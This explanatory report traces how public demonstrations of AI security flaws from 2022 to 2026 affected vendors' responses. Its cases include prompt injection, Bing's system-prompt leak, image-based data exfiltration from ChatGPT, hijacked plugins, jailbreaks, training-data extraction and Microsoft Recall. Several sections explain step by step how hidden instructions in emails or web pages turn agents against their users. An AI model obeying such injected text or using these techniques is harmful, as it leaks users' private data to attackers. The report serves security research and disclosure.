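# How independent security demonstrations shape AI lab deployment decisions

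## Public demonstrations, reporting channels and the ways a vendor can respond

A deployment decision is a vendor's choice to release, delay, restrict, change or withdraw an AI model or one of its features. Vendors, the companies that make these products, usually base that choice on their own tests. Since 2022, outside researchers have also tested AI products and shown publicly how an attacker could turn them against their users or get them to give forbidden help. These demonstrations are now frequent. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Vendors have sometimes changed a product afterwards and sometimes left it alone, depending partly on how the attack works and what the vendor can do about it.

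### How a stranger's email can direct an assistant

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can read mail, browse the web or run code as well as answer questions. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, describe the cycle in which an agent works. The developer supplies standing instructions, known as the system prompt, and the user supplies a task. The model writes some reasoning and requests tool calls, the surrounding software runs them, and the results go back to the model, which decides what to request next. The run ends when the model requests nothing more. At step *t* the model works from

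*H*ₜ = (*s*, *u*, *a*₁ … *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*₁ … *o*ₜ₋₁),

where *s* is the system prompt, *u* the user's task, *a* the model's earlier actions and *o* whatever the tools have returned. The developer and the user write the first two items. Anybody who can send the user an email can write part of the last.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize the morning's unread mail. One message is from a stranger and, below some ordinary text, tells the assistant to forward the user's tax documents to an outside address. When the assistant's mail tool returns the messages, the model's input contains two requests in plain English, one from the user and one from the stranger. If the model follows the stranger's request, it forwards the documents, and the user may see only a normal summary.

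OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) presents this case as hypothetical. It also describes a similar attack the company produced while testing Atlas, a web browser with an agent that clicks and types for its user. A planted email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent resigned on the user's behalf instead.

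Both are examples of prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. The injection is indirect when the attacker hides the text in content that the agent reads for its user, such as a web page, an email or a code comment. Data exfiltration is the transfer of private data out of a system to a place the attacker can read, as with the tax documents. If the assistant processes incoming mail automatically, the attack can work without any action by the victim, which security researchers call a zero-click attack.

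A model will often ignore the stranger's sentence, but nothing in its design guarantees that it will. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C explains why by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on websites. SQL is a language for querying databases. A carelessly built website inserts a visitor's text directly into a query, so a visitor who types database commands can get the database to run them. Programmers can prevent this completely with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command so that the database engine never treats that text as a command.

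A language model receives instructions and data together as a single sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Developers can label part of the sequence as data and train the model to put the user's request first, but the model learns this priority only as a tendency, which well-chosen text can overcome. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" for this reason, and doubts that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection the way programmers can eliminate SQL injection.

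### Bugs, agent flaws and jailbreaks

An ordinary software bug is a mistake in code. For example, if a chat service doesn't check who is requesting a conversation, one customer can open another's. A programmer fixes this by adding the check.

An agent flaw exists where injected text can reach a powerful tool. In the mail assistant, the model can mistake a stranger's sentence for a request, and the forwarding tool then carries it out. The harm depends mostly on the tools. The software developer Simon Willison coined the phrase "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, describes a related rule from Meta that an agent should have no more than two of the three in any session that runs without human approval. Ariel Fogel, a contributor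 to the software-security project OWASP, called both ideas helpful but warned that researchers have made attacks work with only two of the three.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model into giving help that its safeguards should refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that people often conflate jailbreaks with injections, although the user is typically the adversary in a jailbreak and the victim in an indirect injection. Refusing is therefore a good defense against a jailbreak, but a mail assistant that stops work whenever a message looks suspicious has failed its user. For this reason, He and colleagues score a defense on whether the agent still finishes the user's task as well as on whether the attack fails.

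A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests, while a narrow one works only for a single topic or kind of task. Many vendors add a safety classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks dangerous ones, so that an attacker has to get past both the classifier and the model. Even so, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques.

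Jailbreaks and agent flaws both depend on a model-level flaw, a weakness in the model's behavior that programmers cannot fix by correcting a line of code.

### Why retraining lowers the success rate and no more

A vendor can still make a model-level flaw harder to exploit by marking outside text as data, screening that text with a filter, or retraining the model on examples of attacks. How well these defenses work depends heavily on whether the attacker adapts. *Bad Memory* (2026) cites earlier work in which attackers who tailored their methods to the defense bypassed 12 published defenses at rates above 90%. He et al. found a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Averaged over the defenses they tried, the best fixed attack hijacked the agent in 21.7% of cases, and the best adaptive attack, which could change after each failure, did so in 41.8%. They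 ran the adaptive attacks only on 40 especially vulnerable cases, which probably widens the difference.

A finding from November 2026 suggests that retraining a model on more attacks does not necessarily protect it better. Zorz (2026) reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two automated attack tools against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers retrained the model separately on each collection, then tested both versions against three attacks that appeared in neither. At worst, the version trained on the larger collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks (47.5%), and the version trained on the smaller one failed on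 11 (27.5%). The test was small, and the team had chosen tasks that simple attacks could already break, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups they ran.

The researchers attribute the result at least partly to repetition. An attack tool that earns a reward for every success tends to find one trick that works and then reword it thousands of times, so retraining exposes the model to many versions of a few attacks. A June 2026 experiment by He and colleagues, from the same three universities, is consistent with this explanation. When they added RL-Hammer's attacks to the training data, the hijack rate for one unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

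Retraining still helped in the June experiment, lowering the average success rate across all the unseen fixed attacks from 33.3% to 19.6%. But it also made the agent less capable. With no attack present, the agent completed 49.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 61.9%. The November team had a partial remedy, a system called PIPETTE, which rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check each action against the user's request. Off-the-shelf attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, and the agent remained just as useful on clean tasks. Attackers who could revise their text around 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 hard tasks.

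Bigger models and budgets produce better results. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that OpenAI trained against many defending models at once, partly to avoid the same repetition. OpenAI used its attacks to harden GPT-5.6, and in one exercise fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts against that model succeeded. But GPT-5.6 resisted attack only roughly 50% to 89% of the time when tested on attacks and scenarios held out of training, and Wallace and colleagues write that "robustness remains far from solved."

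A low attack success rate is not equivalent to a patch, because email costs almost nothing to send and an attacker can try many times. If each message had an independent 4% chance of success, the probability that at least one of fifty would succeed is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87%. This figure is only an illustration, since real attempts are not independent and a finished product has other safeguards around the model.

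Controls outside the model give firmer protection. David C advises developers to constrain an agent's actions with ordinary code, for instance by denying it privileged tools while it handles mail from strangers. If the assistant has no way to forward documents, a stranger's email cannot trick it into forwarding them. This restriction also makes the assistant less useful, so the vendor has to decide whether the added safety is worth it.

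### How researchers report a flaw

Software security had customs for reporting flaws long before language models existed. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University, has received reports and worked with vendors on fixes since 1988. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* describes the main options for disclosing a flaw. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor privately and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. In full disclosure, the finder publishes everything without waiting for the vendor, often including a proof of concept (a working example of the attack). CERT/CC favors coordinated disclosure because, in its view, users deserve to know about flaws, but publishing before a fix exposes them to attack.

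Custom determines how long researchers wait before publishing a vulnerability. According to TechTarget's *vulnerability disclosure*, most vendors accept 90 days, though researchers have not agreed on a figure. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists publishing as an option for researchers who cannot reach the vendor.

A security advisory is a vendor's public notice describing a flaw in a product and what users should do about it. A CVE is a public identifier for a specific vulnerability, which security tools use to find affected software. The CVE system fits programs that customers install better than it fits AI services. OpenAI's (2025) policy is generally not to reserve a CVE for a flaw on its own servers, and it excludes jailbreaks and other model behavior altogether. The chip maker NVIDIA likewise argues that CVEs should be assigned to applications and frameworks,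 and that developers should address a model's statistical behavior when they design the application.

A bug bounty program pays outsiders for reports of flaws within a stated scope, and vendors disagree about whether that scope should include jailbreaks and prompt injections. The NCSC and the UK's AI Security Institute have backed such programs as a way to find safeguard bypasses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. A safe harbor is a promise not to sue, report or ban researchers who test in good faith under stated rules. Researchers want one because, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, probing a model for harmful answers violates developers' usage policies.

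### A scale of vendor responses

Vendors' responses to a reported flaw fall into six broad kinds. The table applies each to the mail assistant that forwarded the tax documents.

| Response | What the vendor does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| No action | Leaves the assistant as it was, with or without a reply to the researcher | The whole attack |
| Warning in the documentation | Tells users that emails may contain hostile instructions | The whole attack, with the burden of caution on the user |
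| Blocking one attack path | Filters the wording that the researcher used, or retrains the model against it | Other wordings and other routes |
| Restricting a feature | Removes the forwarding tool, or makes the assistant ask before each use | Attacks through other tools, and users who approve without reading |
| Delaying a launch | Holds the assistant back while engineers change it | Whatever the changes fail to cover |
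| Withdrawing a product | Takes the assistant out of service | Nothing, until the vendor brings it back |

The responses are ordered roughly by how much the vendor loses in features, time and sales, from least to most. A larger loss does not always mean better protection. A well-chosen restriction can do more for users than a month's delay that ends in the same design. Retraining counts as blocking an attack path even when it takes enormous computing power, because the product keeps all its functions and some attacks still get through. Sometimes the vendor does not make the choice. In June 2026 the US government shut down access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch, over an alleged narrow jailbreak.

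### Telling cause from coincidence

A change that follows a demonstration may have other causes. The most direct evidence that the demonstration prompted it is the vendor's own statement of its reasons, in an advisory, a release note or a reply to the researcher. Timing is also evidence, particularly if the vendor acts within days and had announced no such plan. A fix that closes the specific route the researcher used is further evidence. The demonstration also has to explain the decision better than other possible causes, such as the vendor's internal tests, real attacks, government pressure or an already scheduled release.

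Timing alone proves little about whether a demonstration led to a change, because AI vendors change their products constantly. A fix that closely matches the demonstrated flaw is less likely to be a coincidence. A vendor's statement is most convincing when it credits an outsider, because the vendor is then admitting that it missed something, and less convincing when it credits the vendor's own staff.

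Evidence about why a vendor acted can conflict, as it does for OpenAI's Atlas browser. OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025, and researchers soon showed that instructions hidden in documents could affect it, as Tech Digest's *OpenAI warns prompt injection attacks remain persistent risk for AI browsers* recounts. In December, OpenAI announced a security update with a retrained model. The timing suggests that the public demonstrations prompted the update, but OpenAI attributed it to a new class of attacks found by its internal automated testing, which it said had also produced strategies absent from outside reports. OpenAI's account better explains the content of the update, though it comes from an interested party.

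The demonstrations may still have affected how soon the update came. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* notes that publicity can force vendors to shift their priorities and resources toward whichever flaw is getting attention. Outsiders can seldom detect this influence unless the vendor admits it.

A vendor that has said nothing publicly about a flaw may still have fixed it. When a vendor repairs a flaw on its own servers, it may issue neither a CVE nor an advisory, and the only public sign of the fix may be a researcher who retries the attack and finds that it no longer works.

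## 2022–2023: Public posts before there was a place to report

Prompt injection became widely known in September 2022, less than three months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3, a language model that other companies built into their own products. A developer would write a fixed instruction, add the customer's text to the end and send the whole string to the model. The data scientist Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter in which the customer's text contained its own instruction. In one, he asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence was an instruction to disregard those directions and output a joke phrase. GPT-3 output the phrase, and did so again when Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks.

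Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), by analogy with SQL injection. He hoped OpenAI could copy the standard defense against SQL injection by letting developers send instructions and data separately. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already accepted them separately and was still vulnerable. Goodside suggested putting the customer's text in quotation marks, but Brian Mastenbrook found a way around that. By September 16, Willison was writing in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection."

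The first target was remoteli.io, a Twitter bot that a recruitment startup released on September 15. It used GPT-3 to reply to anyone who mentioned remote work. Twitter users soon got it to repeat its own instructions and threaten to overthrow the president. They controlled only the text of their tweets, and the bot could only post replies, so the attack did little more than embarrass the startup. But The Decoder noted that the attack required no programming knowledge and was easy to copy.

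### Preamble's private report

The AI security firm Preamble had emailed OpenAI about the problem four months earlier, on May 3, 2022. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble sent more examples the next day, and on May 19 it suggested ways to reduce the risk. It made the report public on September 22. Jon Cefalu, who found the flaw, wrote in a reader comment under Schneier on Security's *Prompt injection extraction attacks against AI systems* (2022) that Preamble published then because the issue was in the news and people were already using the attack in the wild.

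This account comes from Preamble, which has an interest in being credited as first. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022), a post for the security firm NCC Group, also credits Cefalu with the initial report and Goodside with the public one, but it cites Preamble for Cefalu's report. The emails show that OpenAI received a warning, but not what it did next. In *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities*, Preamble says that GPT-3 had no quick fix, so the flaw was still there when it went viral.

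This counts as no action on the scale of vendor responses, as far as outsiders can tell, though OpenAI may have worked on the problem without success. Keeping the report private for four months did not produce a working defense, and developers continued to build products around GPT-3 without access to Preamble's findings.

### Bing Chat's hidden instructions

Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a search chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, on February 7, 2023. The next day, a Stanford student named Kevin Liu got it to print its system prompt, as Ars Technica reported in *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023). The prompt included the chatbot's internal codename, Sydney, and an instruction not to disclose it. Other rules, which Willison (2023) reproduced on February 9, barred the chatbot from writing jokes or poems for influential politicians and described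 the rules as "confidential and permanent."

A language model can generate a plausible but fake set of rules, so one output was weak evidence that the rules were real. But a second student, Marvin von Hagen, obtained matching text by posing as an OpenAI developer, according to MSPoweruser's *New Bing discloses alias 'Sydney,' other original directives after prompt injection attack*. Both students were attacking their own chat sessions and obtained no one else's data. The harm was limited to revealing instructions that Microsoft had meant to keep secret.

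Microsoft or OpenAI then apparently added a filter against Liu's request, but Liu got past it, according to the Forbes article *Hacker Reveals Microsoft’s New AI-Powered Bing Chat Search Secrets*. The filter appeared soon after the leak and targeted only the attack path Liu had used, so his demonstration most likely prompted it. However, the only evidence for the filter is a change in how the chatbot behaved.

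Microsoft made a larger change that month when it limited the length of Bing Chat conversations for every user. It did so after users and journalists published long conversations in which the chatbot had become hostile or strange, not in response to Liu and von Hagen's security demonstration. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) attributes the limits to public concern over these "unsettling outputs" and notes that nobody had needed adversarial prompts to produce them.

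### When the attacker is not the user

Greshake and colleagues are better known for introducing indirect prompt injection. Goodside and Liu had typed their attacks into the model themselves.

Before Bing Chat existed, the team had built mock applications that gave a language model tools for searching, reading web pages, handling email and storing notes. In one test, an email contained instructions to read the user's address book and forward the same message to the contacts. The model followed them, so the message could spread from one assistant to the next like a computer worm. In another, the model saved part of an attack in its notes, and the attacker regained control when the model read them in a later session. The tests used prepared content, and the mock assistants could not contact real systems.

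The team also tested Bing Chat itself. In a sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, the chatbot could read whatever page the user had open, and the researchers hid instructions in pages stored on their own computer. In one session, a researcher played a journalist who asked about the weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked personal questions, obtained the journalist's name and urged the journalist to follow a link containing it. The hidden instructions specified the goal of extracting the name but not how to do it. In other sessions, Bing Chat promoted a fake gift card and denied that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize.

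At the time, Bing Chat ended a session if the user typed a known jailbreak. The same kind of text got through in a web page, apparently because the filter covered the conversation but not the material the chatbot read. Greshake and colleagues did not measure how often their attacks succeeded, but they report that many worked as first written.

They reported their findings to OpenAI and Microsoft, but conceded that it was a "grey area" whether this counted as a new vulnerability, since it was already well known that prompts could steer a model. They describe no fix by either company. The paper most clearly influenced other researchers, who soon had real products to try the technique on.

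### How an image could carry a conversation away

In spring 2023 OpenAI began adding plugins to ChatGPT, mostly made by other companies, that let the chatbot read web pages, search for flights or open a user's mail. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who blogs as wunderwuzzi at Embrace The Red, spent much of the year showing what a hostile web page could do with them.

His most important finding, explained in *ChatGPT Plugins* on May 16, 2023, was that an attacker could use images to get data out of a ChatGPT conversation. ChatGPT could include an image in an answer by writing its web address in Markdown, a notation for formatting text, and the chat window would load the image automatically. A web address can also carry extra text, which the server receives with the request. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to summarize a web page. The page contains hidden instructions for the model to summarize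 the conversation so far and add that summary to the address of an image on the attacker's server. When the chat window requests the image, the summary appears in the attacker's logs. The user does not have to click on anything, and the image can be a single invisible pixel.

The attacker only needed to control some text that ChatGPT would read to access anything the user had discussed in that conversation. Rehberger demonstrated this on his own chats and reported no real victims in his posts.

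Roman Samoilenko had found the same weakness at the end of March, a few days before Rehberger, and Willison (2023) linked to his public description on April 14. Samoilenko's version used a website that secretly altered any text copied from it, so that visitors pasted the attack into ChatGPT. Rehberger reported the problem to OpenAI on April 9 and, in the discussion that followed, stressed that plugins would let attackers exploit it remotely. OpenAI replied that loading images this way was a feature and that it planned no changes. The bug bounty that OpenAI opened that month excluded jailbreaks and other problems with the content of a model's answers.

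Rehberger had found the same weakness in Bing Chat and reported it to Microsoft on April 8, one day before he wrote to OpenAI. Microsoft acknowledged the problem and told him on June 15 that it had fixed it. In *Bing Chat*, on Embrace The Red, he describes the part of the fix he could see, a browser rule that let the chat window load images only from a short list of Microsoft addresses. His earlier attacks no longer worked.

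Because this control sat outside the model, an attacker could still hijack Bing Chat but could no longer use an image on an outside server to collect stolen data. The evidence that Rehberger's report caused the fix is about as strong as this kind of evidence gets, because Microsoft acknowledged the report, closed the route he had described and told him when it had finished.

### Plugins that could act

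Data could also leave through the plugins themselves. On May 28 Rehberger published *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, in which instructions on a web page made ChatGPT open the user's latest email, summarize it and send the summary to an outside server. ChatGPT read the email through a plugin from Zapier, a company that connects online services, and sent the summary through a second plugin that fetched web pages. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because someone else has tricked it into using its legitimate authority.

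Zapier promptly responded to the demonstration by changing its plugin so that users had to confirm each action. Users also had to be logged in to confirm, which Rehberger considered essential because an attacker could otherwise have told ChatGPT to click the confirmation link. OpenAI, whose chatbot had followed the attacker's instructions, left the problem to plugin developers.

OpenAI added a rule that its plugin store would reject plugins that acted without the user's confirmation. Rehberger probably contributed to this. He wrote in *Plugin Vulnerabilities* that he felt "slightly responsible", and OpenAI had mentioned this kind of research in a post without naming anyone. But he found that OpenAI was not enforcing the rule consistently. Of 445 approved plugins, 51 could log in to other services on the user's behalf, and he sampled a few of those and found more that a web page could hijack.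 One, Chat with Code, let a malicious page make a user's private code repositories public. By then he had contacted OpenAI about such problems at least four times, with little response.

OpenAI eventually removed Chat with Code, as Rehberger described in *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*. A Reddit user complained that ChatGPT had posted an issue on the code-hosting site GitHub without being asked, apparently by accident. The subject reached the front page of the forum Hacker News, and a few hours later OpenAI withdrew the plugin for breaking the confirmation rule. Removal is the most severe response on the scale, though it applied to one small product made by another company. Rehberger's demonstration had shown how much damage the plugin could do, but the timing suggests that the public discussion prompted the removal. Other plugins with the same weakness stayed in the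 store.

### From "won't fix" to a partial fix

The image problem remained unfixed through the summer and fall while OpenAI added features that made it more serious. One was Custom Instructions, a set of standing requests that ChatGPT applies to every conversation. Rehberger showed in *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* that an attacker who got text into that setting could receive a summary of each new message. He argued that a fix would have been easy in April and that delay was making it harder, because more and more plugins depended on ChatGPT loading images from anywhere.

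In September he found a way around the limit on how much text fits in a web address. *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT* describes how a hijacked ChatGPT could use a plugin to turn the whole conversation into a document or video, then leak only the link. He sent OpenAI a draft on September 23 and received an automated reply. OpenAI had by then classified his April report as "won't fix." Rehberger's slides for his December talk, *New Important Instructions* (2023), list six other products whose makers had fixed the same weakness by November: Microsoft's Bing Chat and Azure AI, Google's Bard and Vertex AI, Anthropic's Claude, and Discord.

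In November OpenAI let users build and share their own versions of ChatGPT, known as GPTs. Rehberger built one that offered to play tic-tac-toe, asked for the player's email address and password, and sent the answers to his server through a hidden image. OpenAI's automated review rejected his first version but accepted a reworded one. He reported the problem on November 13. OpenAI closed the report two days later as "Not Applicable" and did not answer two follow-up messages, so on December 12 he published *Malicious ChatGPT Agents*.

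The attack still worked on December 19, when Rehberger demonstrated it on a consenting victim. It mostly failed the next day, because ChatGPT's web page now checked with an OpenAI server that an image's address was safe before displaying it. *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes three gaps Rehberger found when he tested the change that morning. The check covered only the web version, which left the iPhone app as exposed as before. It also still approved some addresses on unfamiliar servers. Rehberger tried 36 addresses, each standing for a single letter or digit, and nine got through, enough to leak short pieces of text slowly. Finally, OpenAI had not published the criteria, so outsiders could not tell why the check approved one address and refused another almost identical to it. Willison (2023) welcomed the change but found it "a bit weird" that OpenAI had not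 simply blocked images from outside domains.

OpenAI had moved from taking no action to blocking one attack path, though less completely than Microsoft. Microsoft took 68 days from Rehberger's report to block it, and OpenAI took 255.

Samoilenko and Rehberger's work very likely explains why OpenAI added the check, which closed the route they had described and has no other obvious purpose. The timing is harder to explain. The fix came eight days after the December 12 post, which SecurityWeek covered in *Malicious GPT Can Phish Credentials, Exfiltrate Them to External Server*, but similar posts in May and September had changed nothing. OpenAI was also preparing to open a store for GPTs, which would have put strangers' creations in front of far more users, and its competitors had already shown that a fix was practical. Any of these could have prompted OpenAI to act when it did, and it gave Rehberger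 no explanation.

The route had been closed, but in 2025 Rehberger again got ChatGPT to leak a user's chat history by loading an image, as he showed in *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*.

### Training data from ChatGPT

The last major case of 2023 involved no plugin and no third party's web page. Language models memorize some of the text they learn from, and researchers had already extracted such text from smaller models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, tested how much an outsider could get from larger ones. They call a passage *x* from the training data extractably memorized if an attacker who cannot see that data can still construct a prompt *p* for which

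Gen(*p*) = *x*,

where Gen is the model's procedure for producing text. The output has to match word for word.

ChatGPT at first appeared about 50 times more private than any earlier model on this test. The researchers suspected that its training as a chat assistant was hiding the memorized text rather than removing it. They found a kind of prompt that made the model abandon its chat style and produce training data 150 times as often as in normal use. Since OpenAI keeps its training data secret, they checked the output against nine terabytes of public web text. They recovered more than ten thousand memorized examples for about $200 in fees and estimated that a larger budget would yield over ten times as many.

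The attackers controlled only their own prompts. They could reach whatever the model had memorized, potentially including private information about people who had never used ChatGPT, but not other customers' conversations. The attack worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo and on no other commercial model they tried.

Nasr and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI's competitor Google DeepMind, followed the custom of coordinated disclosure. They found the flaw on July 11, told OpenAI on August 30 and waited 90 days before publishing in late November. Other people had already noticed the same odd behavior in early August and posted about it publicly, without realizing that the output was training data.

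In December, 404 Media reported that ChatGPT had begun to cut off its answers to the kind of request the researchers had used, with a notice that the content might violate OpenAI's content policy or terms of use. The paper is the obvious cause because the blocked requests match its published method, although OpenAI could have made the change at any point after the private report in August. The change again blocked one attack path but left the memorized text in the model, where someone who found a different prompt could still extract it. The notice itself offered little protection because data thieves have no reason to respect terms of use, and researchers who tested the fix now risked breaking them.

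## 2024: A postponed launch and reports closed as safety issues

In 2022 and 2023, researchers mostly attacked products that people were already using, but in May 2024 they got hold of Microsoft's Recall several weeks before its launch. Microsoft announced Recall on May 20 as a feature of Copilot+ PCs, a new line of Windows computers with a chip for running AI models. Recall takes a picture of the screen every few seconds, and AI software on the computer reads the text in each picture so that the user can later search for anything they have seen. Microsoft planned to release Recall with the first Copilot+ PCs on June 18.

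Recall's weakness was how Microsoft stored the text that the AI software had read. Recall is not an AI agent, and attacking it did not require prompt injection.

### A database of everything on the screen

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who once worked at Microsoft, reported at the end of May in *Stealing everything you've ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC* that Recall saved this text in readable form to an ordinary database file in the user's own folder. He had run the software on a PC without the special chip. He found that the file kept messages even after the user deleted them, and that several days of activity took up only about 90 kilobytes.

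To steal the file, an attacker needed to run a malicious program on the victim's computer. Criminals already spread such programs widely, including infostealers, which collect saved passwords from thousands of machines at a time. Beaumont argued that infostealer makers could easily adapt them to steal Recall data too. He tested an off-the-shelf infostealer on his own machine, using only his own data. Microsoft's security software detected it but took more than ten minutes to respond automatically, and by then the infostealer had taken the Recall data.

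Microsoft had told the BBC that hackers could not get at Recall data remotely. In a May 30 reply reproduced by Security Affairs, Beaumont wrote that he had already automated the theft. Microsoft had also stressed that the computer encrypted its disk. Disk encryption protects data on a stolen laptop, but once the owner logs in, Windows decrypts files for any program the owner runs, including malicious ones.

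Days later Alexander Hagenah, another security researcher, released TotalRecall, a free tool that copied everything in Recall's main database. He told Wired that he wanted to show what was possible and encourage Microsoft to change the feature, according to an interview excerpt in Slashdot's *Hacker Tool Extracts All the Data Collected By Windows' New Recall AI*. Pieter Arntz wrote in *Microsoft Recall snapshots can be easily grabbed with TotalRecall tool* that malware would need administrator rights to reach the data, but that this was little reassurance because most infostealers obtain those rights anyway. Beaumont disputed that administrator rights were needed.

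Beaumont had withheld technical details to give Microsoft time to act, while Hagenah published working code. Publishing it put few people at risk because Recall had almost no users yet.

### Why Microsoft postponed Recall

On June 7, Microsoft announced three changes in its *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024). Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on. Users would have to enroll in Windows Hello, which checks a face, fingerprint or PIN, and pass that check again before searching. Microsoft would also encrypt the search database and decrypt it only after the user passed the check. The launch was still set for June 18, but on June 13 Microsoft postponed the feature, and the computers went on sale without it. Microsoft said that members of the Windows Insider Program, who test unfinished versions of Windows, would get Recall first.

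Microsoft very likely added the new encryption because of the researchers' work, since it addressed the weakness that Beaumont had described and Hagenah had made easy to verify. Ars Technica's *Microsoft is reworking Recall after researchers point out its security problems* (2024) made the same connection on the day of the announcement. Microsoft credited "customer feedback" and named no researcher. The reason for the switch to opt-in is less certain. Beaumont had complained that Recall was on by default, but many people disliked the idea of a computer that photographed their screen. He noted that the public reaction was overwhelmingly negative even before his analysis appeared.

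Microsoft was also under pressure from governments. In April, a US government panel, the Cyber Safety Review Board, blamed avoidable errors by Microsoft for a 2023 break-in that let hackers linked to China read senior officials' email. In May, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces privacy law, said it was asking the company about Recall's safeguards. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified to Congress about the company's security failures on June 13, the same day Microsoft postponed Recall.

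These pressures probably made Microsoft quicker to delay Recall, but they had not stopped the company from choosing the original design. On May 3 Microsoft declared security its top priority, and its chief executive told employees that when security conflicted with another goal they should "Do security." Seventeen days later it presented Recall with a plain-text database. The demonstrations gave regulators, reporters and Microsoft's own staff a specific failure to point to. They are the best explanation for the changes of June 7, but the postponement six days later probably had several causes.

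Delaying Recall was also useful because engineers knew how to store its data more safely and needed only time to do it. Delaying a chatbot that is open to prompt injection doesn't produce a fix in the same way. The demonstration was hard to dispute because anyone with a copy of Recall could run TotalRecall and see the same result, whereas a prompt injection may work on one attempt and fail on the next. And because Recall ran on the user's own computer, researchers could test it without an account that the vendor might suspend. That risk led researchers testing online AI services to campaign for a safe harbor that year.

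The launch date also mattered, because Microsoft had to decide by June 18 whether to ship Recall when reporters could show that it was insecure. OpenAI had faced no such deadline over ChatGPT's image weakness, which was also easy to reproduce, because ChatGPT was already on the market. Microsoft could also remove Recall without holding back the computers, which made the delay easier.

### The redesign, and the same researcher two years later

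Microsoft first promised Recall to Windows Insiders within weeks, and then, Neowin reported, in October. It missed both dates. According to a timeline by the blogger Vivian Voss, Insiders received the redesigned version in November 2024, and Microsoft made it generally available on Copilot+ PCs in April 2025, about ten months late.

The new version keeps its encryption keys and decrypts data inside an enclave, an area of memory that the hardware isolates from the rest of Windows, so malware can no longer simply copy a readable database. But the program that shows users their screenshots runs outside the enclave. iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* describes how Hagenah exploited this in 2026 with a new tool, TotalRecall Reloaded. The attacker again needs a malicious program on the victim's computer, but it doesn't need administrator rights. Once the user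 has signed in through Windows Hello, the tool takes over the display program and collects the screenshots and text after the enclave has decrypted them. Hagenah called the enclave itself "rock solid." He also found that he could delete Recall's data, and extract some screenshots and other details, without passing the Windows Hello check.

Hagenah sent Microsoft a full report with source code on March 6, 2026. Microsoft closed the case on April 3, stating that the behavior "operates within the current, documented security design of Recall." According to PC Gamer, Microsoft argued that the authorization period expires and that other limits restrict malicious queries. PC Gamer added that a complete fix would probably require rebuilding the foundations of Windows. A program that runs under a user's account can generally do what that user can do. But Microsoft had claimed in its documentation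 that the design restricts malware that tries to "ride along" when a user signs in, and Hagenah's tool does something close to that.

Hagenah then published his code. He said in a CSO Online article, copied on longform.social, that he wanted security companies to be able to detect the attack before criminals developed their own version. Beaumont tested the new Recall separately and reached a similar conclusion.

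Hagenah's tool helped to delay Recall's launch in 2024, but Microsoft took no action on a comparable report from Hagenah in 2026. By then Recall was on the market, only people who had turned it on were exposed, and the remaining weakness came from the way Windows treats programs in general. Each of these made a change harder to justify or harder to make.

Recall has also introduced ordinary software bugs. MDSec's *Total Recall* (2026) describes one in a background task associated with the feature. An attacker already on the machine could use the bug to gain the highest level of control over Windows, even if Recall was switched off.

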